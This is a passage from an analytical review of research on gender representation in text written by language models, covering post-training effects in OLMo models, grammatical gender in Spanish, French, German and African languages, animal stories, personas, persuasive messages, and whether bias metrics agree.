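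*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the much newer GPT-5.1, with requests for scripts and other media. Contrary to the trend towards women, the average male share was 66 per cent across five general-purpose models and 22 roles. Cooks were 79 per cent male, whereas all four models in *Generating the Modal Worker* made most chefs women.

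Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Chen and colleagues to their more specific prompts, which give a role, a nationality and a language, and to the use of pronouns in one study and names in the other. The second reason is unconvincing. The name method was right for 98.8 per cent of the stories that Chen and colleagues checked by hand, and the program that Kazemi and colleagues used agreed with human annotators 97 per cent of the time when both annotators assigned a gender. Two methods this accurate could not give such different results for the same stories, so the stories must differ.

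The role cannot explain much either, because Chen and colleagues also named an occupation in every prompt. The remaining possible explanations are the nationality, the language and the kind of text. The 66 per cent is not comparable with a figure for English stories about workers, because it is an average over prompts in five languages and ten of the 22 roles are domestic activities such as caring for the elderly. It also does not give GPT-5.1's own share.

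### Does post-training cause the shift?

Chen and colleagues suspected that the surplus of women came from post-training, so they ran their test on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had no post-training. Men were the protagonists in 82 per cent of its stories.

The contrast with GPT-4o is striking, but it does not show what caused the change. The two models are five years apart and differ in size, training data and post-training. GPT-2 XL was also never trained to follow requests, so it may have treated the prompt as a passage to continue. A better test compares versions of one model before and after each stage of training, which is possible only when the developer releases them all, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models.

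Thaler and colleagues made this comparison for OLMo 7B, an early member of the family whose base model leaned male and whose final version leaned female. The base model's female shares correlated strongly with those in its training data, but after post-training the correlation was low to moderate. The table shows how many percentage points the female share in each version's text was above or below the share in the original training data.

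| Sector | Base model | After training on example answers | After further training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Legal | −8.6 | +22.1 | +43.8 |
| Healthcare support | −2.2 | +9.8 | +33.9 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

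The shift towards women was about 50 points in science and engineering but ten or less in construction and repair. *Generating the Modal Worker* found the same division, with women gaining professional jobs and men keeping manual ones, although the two audits used different models and prompts.

Gadhia and colleagues repeated the exercise in October 2026 with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They compared the base model with the versions after three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. They used a regression that accounts for occupation, education and the randomness of word choice to estimate the odds of a female character at each stage, relative to the base model.

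| Stage | Odds relative to base model | 95% interval | If the base share is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 24% | 73% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 26% | 76% | 93% |

The last three columns convert the odds into female shares for three invented starting points. The same change in odds can be large or small in percentage points, depending on the starting share, and odds 3.14 times as high do not mean that women are 3.14 times as common.

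All three intervals are well above 1, so the post-trained versions wrote about women more often than the base model did. Most of the increase came with the first stage. The evidence that each later stage added to it is much weaker, because the intervals overlap almost completely.

Occupation affected the worker's gender far more than the training stage did. Compared with an artist, the odds that the worker was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary, 0.23 times as high for an engineer and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter, so the odds for a secretary were more than a thousand times those for a carpenter. A university degree doubled the odds of a woman (2.03), almost as large an effect as that of supervised fine-tuning.

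### The base model already leaned towards women

Post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 3 base model already favoured women. Gadhia and colleagues ran a preliminary test on 84 occupations, and for nearly all of them the base model's female share was higher than in the American workforce. They chose their final 15 occupations partly from these results, which could have exaggerated the lean toward women in those 15, but not in the full 84.

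The OLMo 7B base model leaned the other way. Post-training therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies, but their prompts may. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", while Gadhia and colleagues' prompt for theirs mentioned filling in a name, gender and ethnicity. Asking a model to invent a person may produce more women than leaving it to choose a pronoun while continuing a sentence about work.

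Another possibility is that the newer base model learned from text that older, post-trained models had written. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found hundreds of web pages featuring Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, two fictional experts that Claude models often invent. A base model trained on enough such pages would pick up the older models' habits, including any tendency to overrepresent women. None of these studies tests this idea.

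Both OLMo studies also gave the base model different prompts from the post-trained versions, because a base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. The change of prompt could account for part of the measured rise. Researchers could check this by giving the base model's prompt to the post-trained versions, which can also continue text.

### Is the tuning data too balanced to explain it?

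OLMo 3's fine-tuning data contains 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, a ratio of 1.08 to 1, whereas fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. Mentions of the 15 occupations in this data were mostly male, so Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the overall surplus of female words nor the occupation mentions explain the rise in female characters.

The model did not simply copy the proportions in this data, but the data may still have influenced it. A classifier determined the gender of each occupation mention from the user's request, whereas fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the answers, and the workers in those could have a different mix of genders. The check also covers only the first stage, so it leaves out the preference data.

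An overall total can also hide a small set of influential texts. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models, including a version of OLMo 3, write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories, compared with just under 4 per cent of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data (3,053 of 78,958). "Elias" was about 46 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the post-training fiction.

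If such a small share of the data can determine the names and places in a model's stories, a few thousand stories about female scientists could similarly affect its characters' gender, yet they would barely change a count over two million examples. Hamilton and Mimno's evidence for the cause is circumstantial because they did not retrain the model without the lighthouse stories. Retraining without a chosen set of stories would be the decisive experiment for gender as well.

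### Other explanations for the surplus of women

Many researchers suspect that developers deliberately corrected for a male skew and went too far. Chen and colleagues suggest this, and Finkley and colleagues cite an earlier study by Spillner that offers a similar interpretation. Spillner found a surplus of women in ChatGPT's stories about female-dominated fields and some male-dominated ones. There is little direct evidence of deliberate correction. *Generating the Modal Worker* refers to documented tuning for diversity at Google, but the document is a company post about Gemini's image generation, not its text generation.

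When Kazemi and colleagues added an instruction to "include diverse and balanced representation across genders", seven of the eight models went past the balance in the human survey and favoured women. The instruction "do not default to a male protagonist" had the same effect. A story with one main character cannot be gender-balanced by itself, and the model has no record of its other stories. If it avoids a man each time, all its main characters will be women. Post-training that discourages male defaults could produce a female majority in the same way, without anyone intending it.

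Another possible explanation is that post-training exaggerates tendencies already present in the base model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) summarises research in which preference training greatly reduced the variety of a model's output. If a base model makes 60 per cent of doctors women and post-training strengthens the more likely gender, the share could rise to 95 per cent. This would explain the near-uniform personas in *Generating the Modal Worker*.

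Temperature controls how random the word choice is, and lowering it makes likely words even more likely. In the regression by Gadhia and colleagues for OLMo 3, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplies the odds that the worker is a woman by about 2.6, slightly more than supervised fine-tuning does. A female majority can therefore grow a great deal without the model learning anything new about gender. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling settings hardly mattered for OLMo 7B, but the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7.

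Other results count against exaggeration as the explanation. It should make word choice more predictable, but word choice in OLMo 3 became slightly less predictable after post-training, although an average over 300 words reveals little about the choice of gender. Most of the rise also came from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, the stage that earlier researchers mainly blame. Exaggeration alone should also make male jobs more male, but in OLMo 7B even construction and repair shifted towards women. Something must therefore have shifted that model towards women in general, whether or not exaggeration also played a part.

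### One name can decide the count

Loss of variety can also make a gender share depend on a single invented person. In March 2026 Brzozowski and Chung gave each of 20 models 30 prompts for a fictional expert. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in about 20 of the 30 responses from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Aris Thorne appeared in 28 of the 30 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An audit based on names would correctly count mostly female experts for the first model and almost only male ones for the second, since Aris is usually a man's name, but each result would come largely from one character.

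Such defaults can disappear with the next release. Elena Vasquez appeared in only two of 30 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three of 30 from Claude Opus 4.7. Other female names may have replaced hers, so these counts don't show whether the models write about fewer women, and Brzozowski and Chung did not count genders. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 models and found that banning the most common names mainly led the models to repeat new ones. If the new most common name is a man's, the female share could fall sharply between two versions of a model. An audit can guard against this by publishing the number of different names behind each share and recalculating the share without the most common one.

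## Do the findings hold in other languages and other kinds of story?

The female majorities in recent audits come mostly from English texts about people at work. Audits of other languages and other kinds of story often find more men, but some of that difference comes from grammar.

### What grammatical gender does to the counts

English shows a person's gender mainly in pronouns and a few nouns. In Spanish, French and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for objects. An occupation noun usually matches the person's gender, so in Spanish a male doctor is "doctor" and a female doctor is "doctora".

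Counting with a translation of HELM's word lists would miss these endings and miscount other words. Spanish uses "su" for both "his" and "her". The French phrase "sa mère" can mean "his mother" or "her mother", because "sa" agrees with the gender of the mother, not of her child. German "sie" can mean "she" or "they".

A harder problem is the generic masculine, the use of a masculine form for a mixed group or for someone whose gender is unknown. "Doctores" can mean male doctors or doctors in general. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to find the words for people in Spanish sentences and label their grammatical gender, counting generic masculines as male. For the English versions of the same sentences, it counts nine listed words for each gender. The table converts the counts for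 1,000 sentences from each source into HELM's score.

| Source | Male share, English | Male share, Spanish | Score, English | Score, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament debates | 58% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Web pages | 52% | 80% | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Global Voices articles | 59% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| News | 75% | 86% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The two versions describe the same people, so the gap must come from the languages and the methods. Derner and colleagues warn that the methods are very different. The English list matched only 31 words in the web pages, while GPT-4 Turbo found 307 in the Spanish version.

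Grammar can also inflate the female count. "La persona" (the person) is feminine even when the person is a man. Nouns like this, whose gender stays the same whoever they describe, made up 5.8 per cent of the Spanish words for people, and about three quarters of them counted as feminine. Without them, the overall ratio would rise from 4.6 male words per female word to about 5.9.

Counting a generic masculine as male is a mistake when measuring how many men a text describes, but it is easier to defend when predicting whom readers will imagine. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which French and German speakers tended to understand masculine plurals as referring to men, even for jobs such as beautician. English speakers, whose nouns gave no such cue, followed the stereotype of each job.

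Doyen and Todirascu also gave six models everyday French prompts that mentioned no particular person. A generic masculine appeared in 27.6 per cent of answers when the prompt had none, and in 78.6 per cent when it had one. The first figure is low mainly because many answers mentioned no people. Among those that did, about 69 to 76 per cent contained a generic masculine, and the rate in human-written answers was not significantly different. A surplus of masculine words in a model's French may therefore be ordinary French usage.

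Grammatical gender can reveal the gender of a first-person narrator. A French applicant who writes "I am motivated" has to choose between "motivé" and "motivée". Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *You'll be a nurse, my son!*, found twice as many masculine as feminine markers in French cover letters written by models, and eight times as many in Italian ones. Some of these masculine forms may be defaults for an applicant of unknown gender, though an employer would probably still picture a man.

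### Measuring associations in German

Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, built five German datasets and tested eight models on them. Two contain questions: a German version of BBQ, and a set of sexist and anti-sexist statements that the model accepts or rejects. The other three contain prompts for texts about a person whose gender is given, a person who fits a stereotype, or a person with no further description.

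They applied the log-ratio score to the first of these three sets, which has 5,992 prompts built from names, family words and occupations. They compared whole texts about women with whole texts about men instead of looking for nearby gendered words.

Gendered endings in German would distort this comparison. Suppose "Lehrerin" (female teacher) appears 40 times in the texts about women and "Lehrer" (male teacher) 40 times in the texts about men. Each word would look completely tied to one gender, even though the model wrote about equal numbers of women and men teachers. Gnadt and colleagues therefore removed the gendered endings before counting, which turns both words into "Lehrer" and gives a score of 0. This works because the prompt already specifies the person's gender. An audit of which gender a model gives to teachers would have to keep the endings, because they show the teacher's gender.

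The most gendered words included "football", "goal" and "club" for men, and "boutique", "fashion industry" and "brush stroke" for women. These themes recurred across models, which makes them more credible than any single score. But Gnadt and colleagues note that some names, such as Greta and Muhamed, led the models to write about famous people. A few names shared with footballers could likewise add football words to the male texts.

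The German scores cover every word that occurred at least twice, whereas Qian and colleagues required more than 20 co-occurrences. Small counts often produce extreme scores by chance, and a word that occurs three times cannot score 0, because the most even split possible, two to one, gives 0.69. The German scores are usable for common words and for themes that many words share, but a list of the highest scores will contain many rare words.

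To check for chance, Gnadt and colleagues randomly divided the texts about women into two halves, calculated the same score between the halves, and did the same for men. Scores between the genders were further from 0 than scores within each gender, so chance alone does not explain them. The differences were small, however, and endings that the program failed to remove may account for part of them. The check also cannot rule out the effect of famous people, because random halves contain the same names. Putting different names in each half would rule out that effect.

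*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) applies a similar log ratio to stories in several languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. In every language tested, the models with about 8 billion parameters used words about warmth and community more often in stories about female characters. The ratios for a model with 1 billion parameters were close to zero.

### Two German words for "person"

Prompts that don't specify a gender are harder to write in German. "Die Person" is grammatically feminine and "der Mensch" (the human being) is masculine, although both can refer to anyone. Gnadt and colleagues used both nouns in six neutral prompts, such as "Describe a fictional person", and collected about 2,000 texts from each model.

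The table gives the share of characters who were women and the share whose gender matched the noun's grammatical gender. The last two columns are estimates calculated from those figures, assuming each noun accounted for half of the texts.

| Model | Women | Gender matches the noun | Women after "Person" | Women after "Mensch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% | 98% | 44% |
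| EuroLLM 9B | 70% | 57% | 77% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% | 94% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 38% | 79% | 67% | 9% |
| Occiglot 7B | 29% | 66% | 45% | 13% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% | 56% | 35% | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 28% | 65% | 43% | 13% |

If the assumption holds, GPT-4o mini wrote mostly about women, by a wide margin, after "Person" and mostly about men after "Mensch". Audits that each used only one of these nouns would have reported opposite leans.

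Part of this effect could be a counting error. A text about "die Person" has to refer back to the noun as "sie", even if the person could be of any gender, and a program may count "sie" as "she". Gnadt and colleagues reduced this risk by combining a word count with a language model's classification and accepting a label only when the two agreed. The resulting labels were correct for 95 per cent of the 240 texts they checked by hand.

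### Scripts in Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili and Hausa

Most audits compare models with American data, whatever the language. Kazemi and colleagues instead surveyed 260 people in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Respondents rated who usually does each of 12 occupations and ten domestic activities in their country, on a five-point scale from −2 ("almost always" men) to +2 ("almost always" women). The American answers correlated closely with official employment figures (0.95). The Indian answers did too for formal jobs (0.89), but much less closely across all 12 occupations (0.42), perhaps because official surveys undercount women's informal work.

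The researchers then asked eight models the survey question and, separately, asked them for scripts and other media about someone in each role. The direct answers of the five general-purpose models correlated at 0.81 with local opinion. Across all eight models, the average score was 0.72 steps further towards men in the generated media than in the direct answers. Three other ways of scoring the direct answers gave shifts of 0.42 to 0.58 steps, so a cautious estimate is about half a step.

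The shift varied greatly between languages. The male shares below count a text without a single gendered protagonist as half male.

| Language of the prompt | Male share, direct question | Male share, generated media |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Swahili | 47% | 62% |
| Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| English, four nationalities | 41% to 47% | 51% |

The paper reports exactly 51.3 per cent for English media about Americans, Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians. The researchers probably pooled the four nationalities. If so, the figure cannot show whether nationality matters in English.

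Grammar may explain some of the pattern. The Hindi example prompt uses the masculine noun "vyakti" (person) with a masculine verb form, which may have nudged models towards men, as "Mensch" did in German. The Hausa example refers to Nigerians in the plural, which avoids choosing between a masculine and a feminine singular. If models responded with groups of people, the scoring would have pulled the male share towards 50 per cent and could have hidden a lean towards men.

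Yoruba and Swahili pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", so grammar cannot have influenced the models in the same way. The lack of gendered pronouns also makes the characters' gender harder to measure. The study's human annotators checked the automatic labels by reading English translations, and translating into English often requires choosing "he" or "she". If the translations defaulted to "he", the annotators would have confirmed male labels that the original text did not support. The 97 per cent agreement with annotators is therefore weaker evidence of a male lean in these two languages than it seems.

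### Did the models learn it from films?

Kazemi and colleagues point out that the male share in the generated media, 66 per cent for the general-purpose models, approaches the roughly 75 per cent found in studies of film and television. They suggest that the models reflect the media in their training data. Training data may also explain why UlizaLlama3 was the only one of the eight models to shift towards women, since its developers tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers.

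The match with film is weaker for individual roles. In a panel of films from several countries, women were 15.7 per cent of doctors and healthcare managers and 9.5 per cent of political officials. The study's scores for all eight models convert to about 42 per cent women among doctors and 34 per cent among legislators.

The male share of doctors fell from 70 per cent in the models' direct answers to 58 per cent in the media, and the male share of legislators fell from 86 to 67 per cent. The share rose from 7 to 38 per cent for primary teachers and from 21 to 74 per cent for cooks. Kazemi and colleagues explain the falls by a lack of room for a further male shift, but a share of 70 per cent could still rise by 30 points. In the media, the models seem to have written about men more often overall and separated the jobs by gender less sharply than in their direct answers.

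Adding instructions to the prompt did not fix the problem. Asking for balance, or telling the model not to default to a man, made it overshoot towards women and disrupted the pattern across roles. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with local opinion fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. A third instruction, to match the real demographics of the role in that country, avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement. The researchers did not test an unrelated instruction, so some of the change could come from adding any sentence at all.

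### When a character needs no gender

A writer can tell a story about an animal without giving it a gender. Finkley and colleagues asked six models to continue an English story in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. An earlier survey had given 1,327 people almost the same task, with the river as the destination. The table shows how the models and the people referred to the animal.

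| Writer | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
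| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

The models used neutral forms more often than people did, but when they chose a gender, they almost always chose male. More than half of the few female animals were cats, and only eight of 3,400 bears were female.

Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal. That figure compares the models' stories from all four settings with people's stories from the river setting only. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of the animals were female and 31.6 per cent were male. The models therefore wrote about female animals roughly a fifth as often as people did, and about male animals roughly four fifths as often, so neutral wording replaced a much larger share of the females than of the males.

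The true number of female animals is probably even lower. In the sample checked by hand, the program that resolved the pronouns found every female animal, but a fifth of the animals it labelled female were not female.

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can contribute to erasure. Their data show that the two can occur together, but not that neutrality causes erasure. OLMo 3 used neutral forms most often and had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 used them least and had very few female animals. A developer who removed the neutral forms without changing the 95 to 5 split of male to female animals would mostly add male animals.

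### Why do English stories about workers lean the other way?

Kazemi and colleagues' scoring method cannot explain the contrast. They counted texts without a gendered protagonist as half male, which can move the male share towards 50 per cent but never past it. Texts with mostly female protagonists therefore could not have produced a male share of 51 per cent, as in English, or 84 per cent, as in Hindi.

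Language explains more, since most of the male surplus in the four-country study comes from Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, and the English media were close to balanced. But the stories that Chen and colleagues collected were still far from an even split, with men making up less than 20 per cent of the characters in the typical occupation. The roles may account for some of this gap, since the four-country list includes farmers and craft workers, and models in English audits also tend to make manual workers men.

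The share of women also varied by model, from 28 to 93 per cent with identical German prompts. It was 71 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 38 per cent for an uncensored version, which is the same model with its refusal mechanism removed. This fits the suspicion that post-training contributes to the female lean, although the edit that removes refusals may change other behaviour too.

The clearest evidence that the kind of story matters comes from GPT-4o, which was tested in both English studies. It made most workers women in the stories about occupations, but 93 per cent of the animals it gave a gender were male. Neither the language nor the model family can explain the difference. Finkley and colleagues expected that developers had adjusted their models for stories about doctors and flight attendants but not for talking animals, and the result is consistent with that. However, the studies also differed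 in story length and in how they identified gender. One used prompts that requested a character's full name, while the other limited stories to three sentences and relied on pronouns. Asking GPT-4o for three-sentence stories about a doctor and a bear, and counting pronouns in both, would show whether the difference remains when length and method are the same.

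## Does a more equal count mean less bias?

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, 50 about women and 50 about men, with equal numbers of male and female words. The association score for "engineer" is 0, the best possible result. It would still be 0 if every man in the stories designed a bridge and every woman gave a talk about being a woman in engineering, because the score doesn't measure how the text describes men and women.

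### More women than in the workforce

Mickel and colleagues studied both questions by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. Some prompts, such as "Generate a persona of a [occupation]", named no gender. Others added "who is a woman", "who is a man" or "who is a non-binary person".

They first collected 200 texts per occupation from each model without naming a gender, and compared the share of women with 2024 US labour statistics. For most occupations, women outnumbered men in the texts and were more common than in the workforce. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 wrote about women more often than the older GPT-3.5, except in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter, where the share hardly changed. Jobs that women already dominate did not become more balanced.

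Mickel and colleagues report standard errors below 0.003 and conclude that each percentage is accurate to the nearest point. These errors are about 14 times too small. For a share of 50 per cent in 200 texts, the standard error is 0.035, which gives a margin of about seven percentage points. The published figures match a calculation that divides by the number of texts instead of its square root. The general surplus of women is large enough to remain clear after the correction, but a gap of a few points between two models in one occupation may be due to chance.

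Despite the surplus of women, the models produced few non-binary people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced none in any occupation. GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63 occupations, and in only 12 did it exceed 1.6 per cent, the non-binary share of Americans that Mickel and colleagues use for comparison.

### Which words set women and men apart?

To compare descriptions, the researchers generated more texts until they had 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt. They skipped occupations in which either gender made up less than 10 per cent of the texts, which left fewer than 36 of the 63. The results on portrayal do not cover nurses, for example, because the models always gave nurses the same gender.

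They then searched for words that were unusually common in the texts about one gender, using a modified version of a 2023 test by Cheng and colleagues. For each word, the test compares the odds of finding it in the two sets of texts and divides by the uncertainty:

z = [ log(odds in texts about women) − log(odds in texts about men) ] / √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two sets, each with a smoothing amount added. Suppose "empathy" occurs 30 times in the texts about women and 10 times in an equal amount of text about men, and the smoothing adds 5 to each count. The score is roughly log(35/15) / √(1/35 + 1/15), or 2.7. With raw counts of 3 and 1, the ratio between them is the same but the score is only 0.5. Mickel and colleagues keep words that score at least 1.96, so they would keep "empathy" in the first case but not the second.

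The smoothing amounts come from a mixture of ordinary English and the generated texts. Mickel and colleagues introduced this mixture because the earlier test often picked out words such as "the" and "be". Even so, some words will pass the threshold by chance when a program tests thousands of them. Mickel and colleagues' lists for GPT-4o-mini's software engineers, which combine both kinds of prompt, include "diversity", "advocacy" and "yoga" for women, and "gaming", "startup" and "kubernetes" (a software tool) for men. Any one of these words is weak evidence, but themes that recur across jobs and models are harder to attribute to chance.

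### Comparing unprompted and prompted portrayals

A difference in wording could be harmless variation. Mickel and colleagues therefore checked whether it resembled the difference that appears when the prompt states a gender. They represent each distinctive word as a vector and find its nearest neighbour in two reference lists, one from texts about prompted women and one from texts about prompted men:

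portrayal score = average distance to the prompted women's words − average distance to the prompted men's words

If the distinctive words for unprompted female engineers are an average distance of 0.40 from the first list and 0.55 from the second, the score is −0.15. The score is negative when the words are closer to those for prompted women and positive when they are closer to those for prompted men.

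If a model chose the gender at random and changed only the pronouns, any other distinctive words would appear by chance, and women and men would get about the same score. But in every occupation and model that Mickel and colleagues could test, the words for unprompted women were closer to those for prompted women than the words for unprompted men were. The difference was highly significant for all three models.

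Some of this separation may come from names and gendered nouns. Mickel and colleagues describe removing only pronouns before this step, and the published lists contain words such as "women" and "male", and first names such as Alice and Nathaniel. A female name is likely to be close to other female names in a vector space, whatever the text says about the person. Repeating the calculation without names and gendered nouns would show how much of the separation comes from the descriptions themselves.

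The themes do not depend on names, however. The researchers removed names, grouped the distinctive words into 1,500 clusters of related meaning, and looked for clusters that were clearly associated with one gender in at least three occupations for every model. They found 30. Most were associated with women, including clusters with "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "awards" and "diversity". A cluster with "sports" and "basketball" was associated with men.

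Whether these differences are harmful is more debatable. "Awards" and "inspire" are compliments, but Mickel and colleagues argue that stories of inspiring women credit success to individual effort and hide the obstacles that others face. They also argue that linking women with "diversity" and "advocate" makes fixing inequality their job, and cite research in which women at work report pressure to take on this role. Text that gives women this role may therefore be accurate, so the dispute is again about whether a model should match the world or an ideal, as it is when counts are compared with workforce shares.

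### Did the stereotypes get stronger?

Women appeared more often in text from GPT-4o-mini than in text from GPT-3.5, and the portrayal scores moved further apart. When the prompt did not specify a gender, the women in the text became more like those written when the prompt asked for a woman, and the same was true of men. For software engineers, cooks and chefs, the scores doubled for both genders.

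The evidence that stereotyping increased is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. The p-values for the change are 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Longer texts may also have contributed to the measured increase. Mickel and colleagues print a GPT-4o-mini biography that is about twice as long as their GPT-3.5 examples. Longer texts contain more words to count, so more real differences reach statistical significance, and chance differences make up a smaller share of those that do. The score could then rise even if the newer model described women and men no more differently than the older one did. Cutting both models' texts to the same length would test this.

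These results give no evidence that portrayals of women and men became more alike as women became more common, but a developer who looked only at the share of women in male-dominated jobs would have recorded progress.

### Messages written to women and men

The count can also be equal by design. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. For example, one pair asked for a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. There were 150 pairs of requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the two responses in each pair on 19 categories, including politeness, directness, and appeals to emotion or logic. It compared each pair in both orders, because models used as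 judges can favour whichever text comes first.

All 13 models wrote differently to women and men. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, and to emphasise the relationship. Texts for men were more direct and relied more on logic and practical goals. Llama 3.3's message inviting a brother to learn a language together described this as "a game-changer" for their careers. Its message to a sister described the quality time they would spend together.

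Newer models were not consistently more even-handed. GPT-5 had a significantly larger total gap than GPT-4.1 in the personal messages. The total is the sum of the average differences in all 19 categories, ignoring their direction. Categories such as "communal", "relational" and "affectionate" overlap, so one change in tone can add to the total several times. The directions of the differences are therefore more informative than the total.

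GPT-4o may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect. A message that begins "Hey bro" reveals that the recipient is a man, which might lead GPT-4o to rate the rest as more direct. The prompts are also slightly unnatural, since few people would write "my female coworker" unless her gender mattered to the request. A model could reasonably treat the phrase as an instruction to adapt the message. Pauli and colleagues accept that personalisation can be desirable, but argue that this kind risks reinforcing traditional roles.

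### Do short tests predict longer texts?

If one model is less biased than another, different measures should agree that it is. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine models, including GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They compared a short artificial test, which they call a "trick test", with three tasks closer to ordinary use.

In the short test, Lum and colleagues give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "accountant is", and record how likely each of 11 male and 11 female words is to come next. The three longer tasks are to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a paragraph for someone learning English. All four use the same 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male. In the longer tasks, Lum and colleagues label each text by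 the majority of its gendered pronouns and leave out texts that have none.

They then calculate three scores from the male and female shares for each occupation:

neutrality = average of |male share − female share|

skew = average of (male share − female share)

stereotype = average of (share of the stereotypical gender − share of the other gender)

Neutrality is twice HELM's association distance, with texts counted instead of words. The results are therefore directly relevant to count scores. The table shows the three scores for imaginary models that write only about engineers and nurses.

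| Male share, engineers | Male share, nurses | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first model has an equal overall count and the strongest stereotypes. The second writes far more about women than about men, but its text is much less stereotyped because most of its engineers are women too.

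Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between results on the short test and results on the longer tasks. Using the short test to choose among the nine models would have been no better than guessing at finding the least biased model on a longer task. Results on one longer task also mostly didn't predict results on another, even though the tasks shared the same occupations, formulas and way of assigning gender.

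The first version of *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased of the three on all the short tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of score and longer task. Guessing at random among the three models would be right in three of the nine on average.

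Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A correlation among nine must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and several of the models belong to the same family. Chance error in the longer tasks could also hide some agreement. In the first version, each Llama 2 model wrote 30 texts per occupation and each of Google's PaLM models wrote 64. An even-handed model would be expected to get a neutrality score of about 0.15 by chance with 30 texts and 0.10 with 64, which put the Llama models at a slight disadvantage.

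Even with these reservations, the study does not support treating a score on one task as a general property of a model. HELM's rankings for news summaries were similarly inconsistent. Lum and colleagues also caution that they did not validate their tasks as realistic, and they say that a teacher who wants balanced exercises should test the exact prompts used in class.

Other kinds of bias measure also often disagree. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *Textual entailment is not a better bias metric than token probability* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) found very low correlations, across seven model families, between measures based on word probabilities and measures based on whether one sentence implies another. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey,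 Ji and Evans, 2025) found that common measures, including some based on the distance between distributions, did not reliably reflect which groups lost out in decisions about limited resources.

### Eight criteria for a measure

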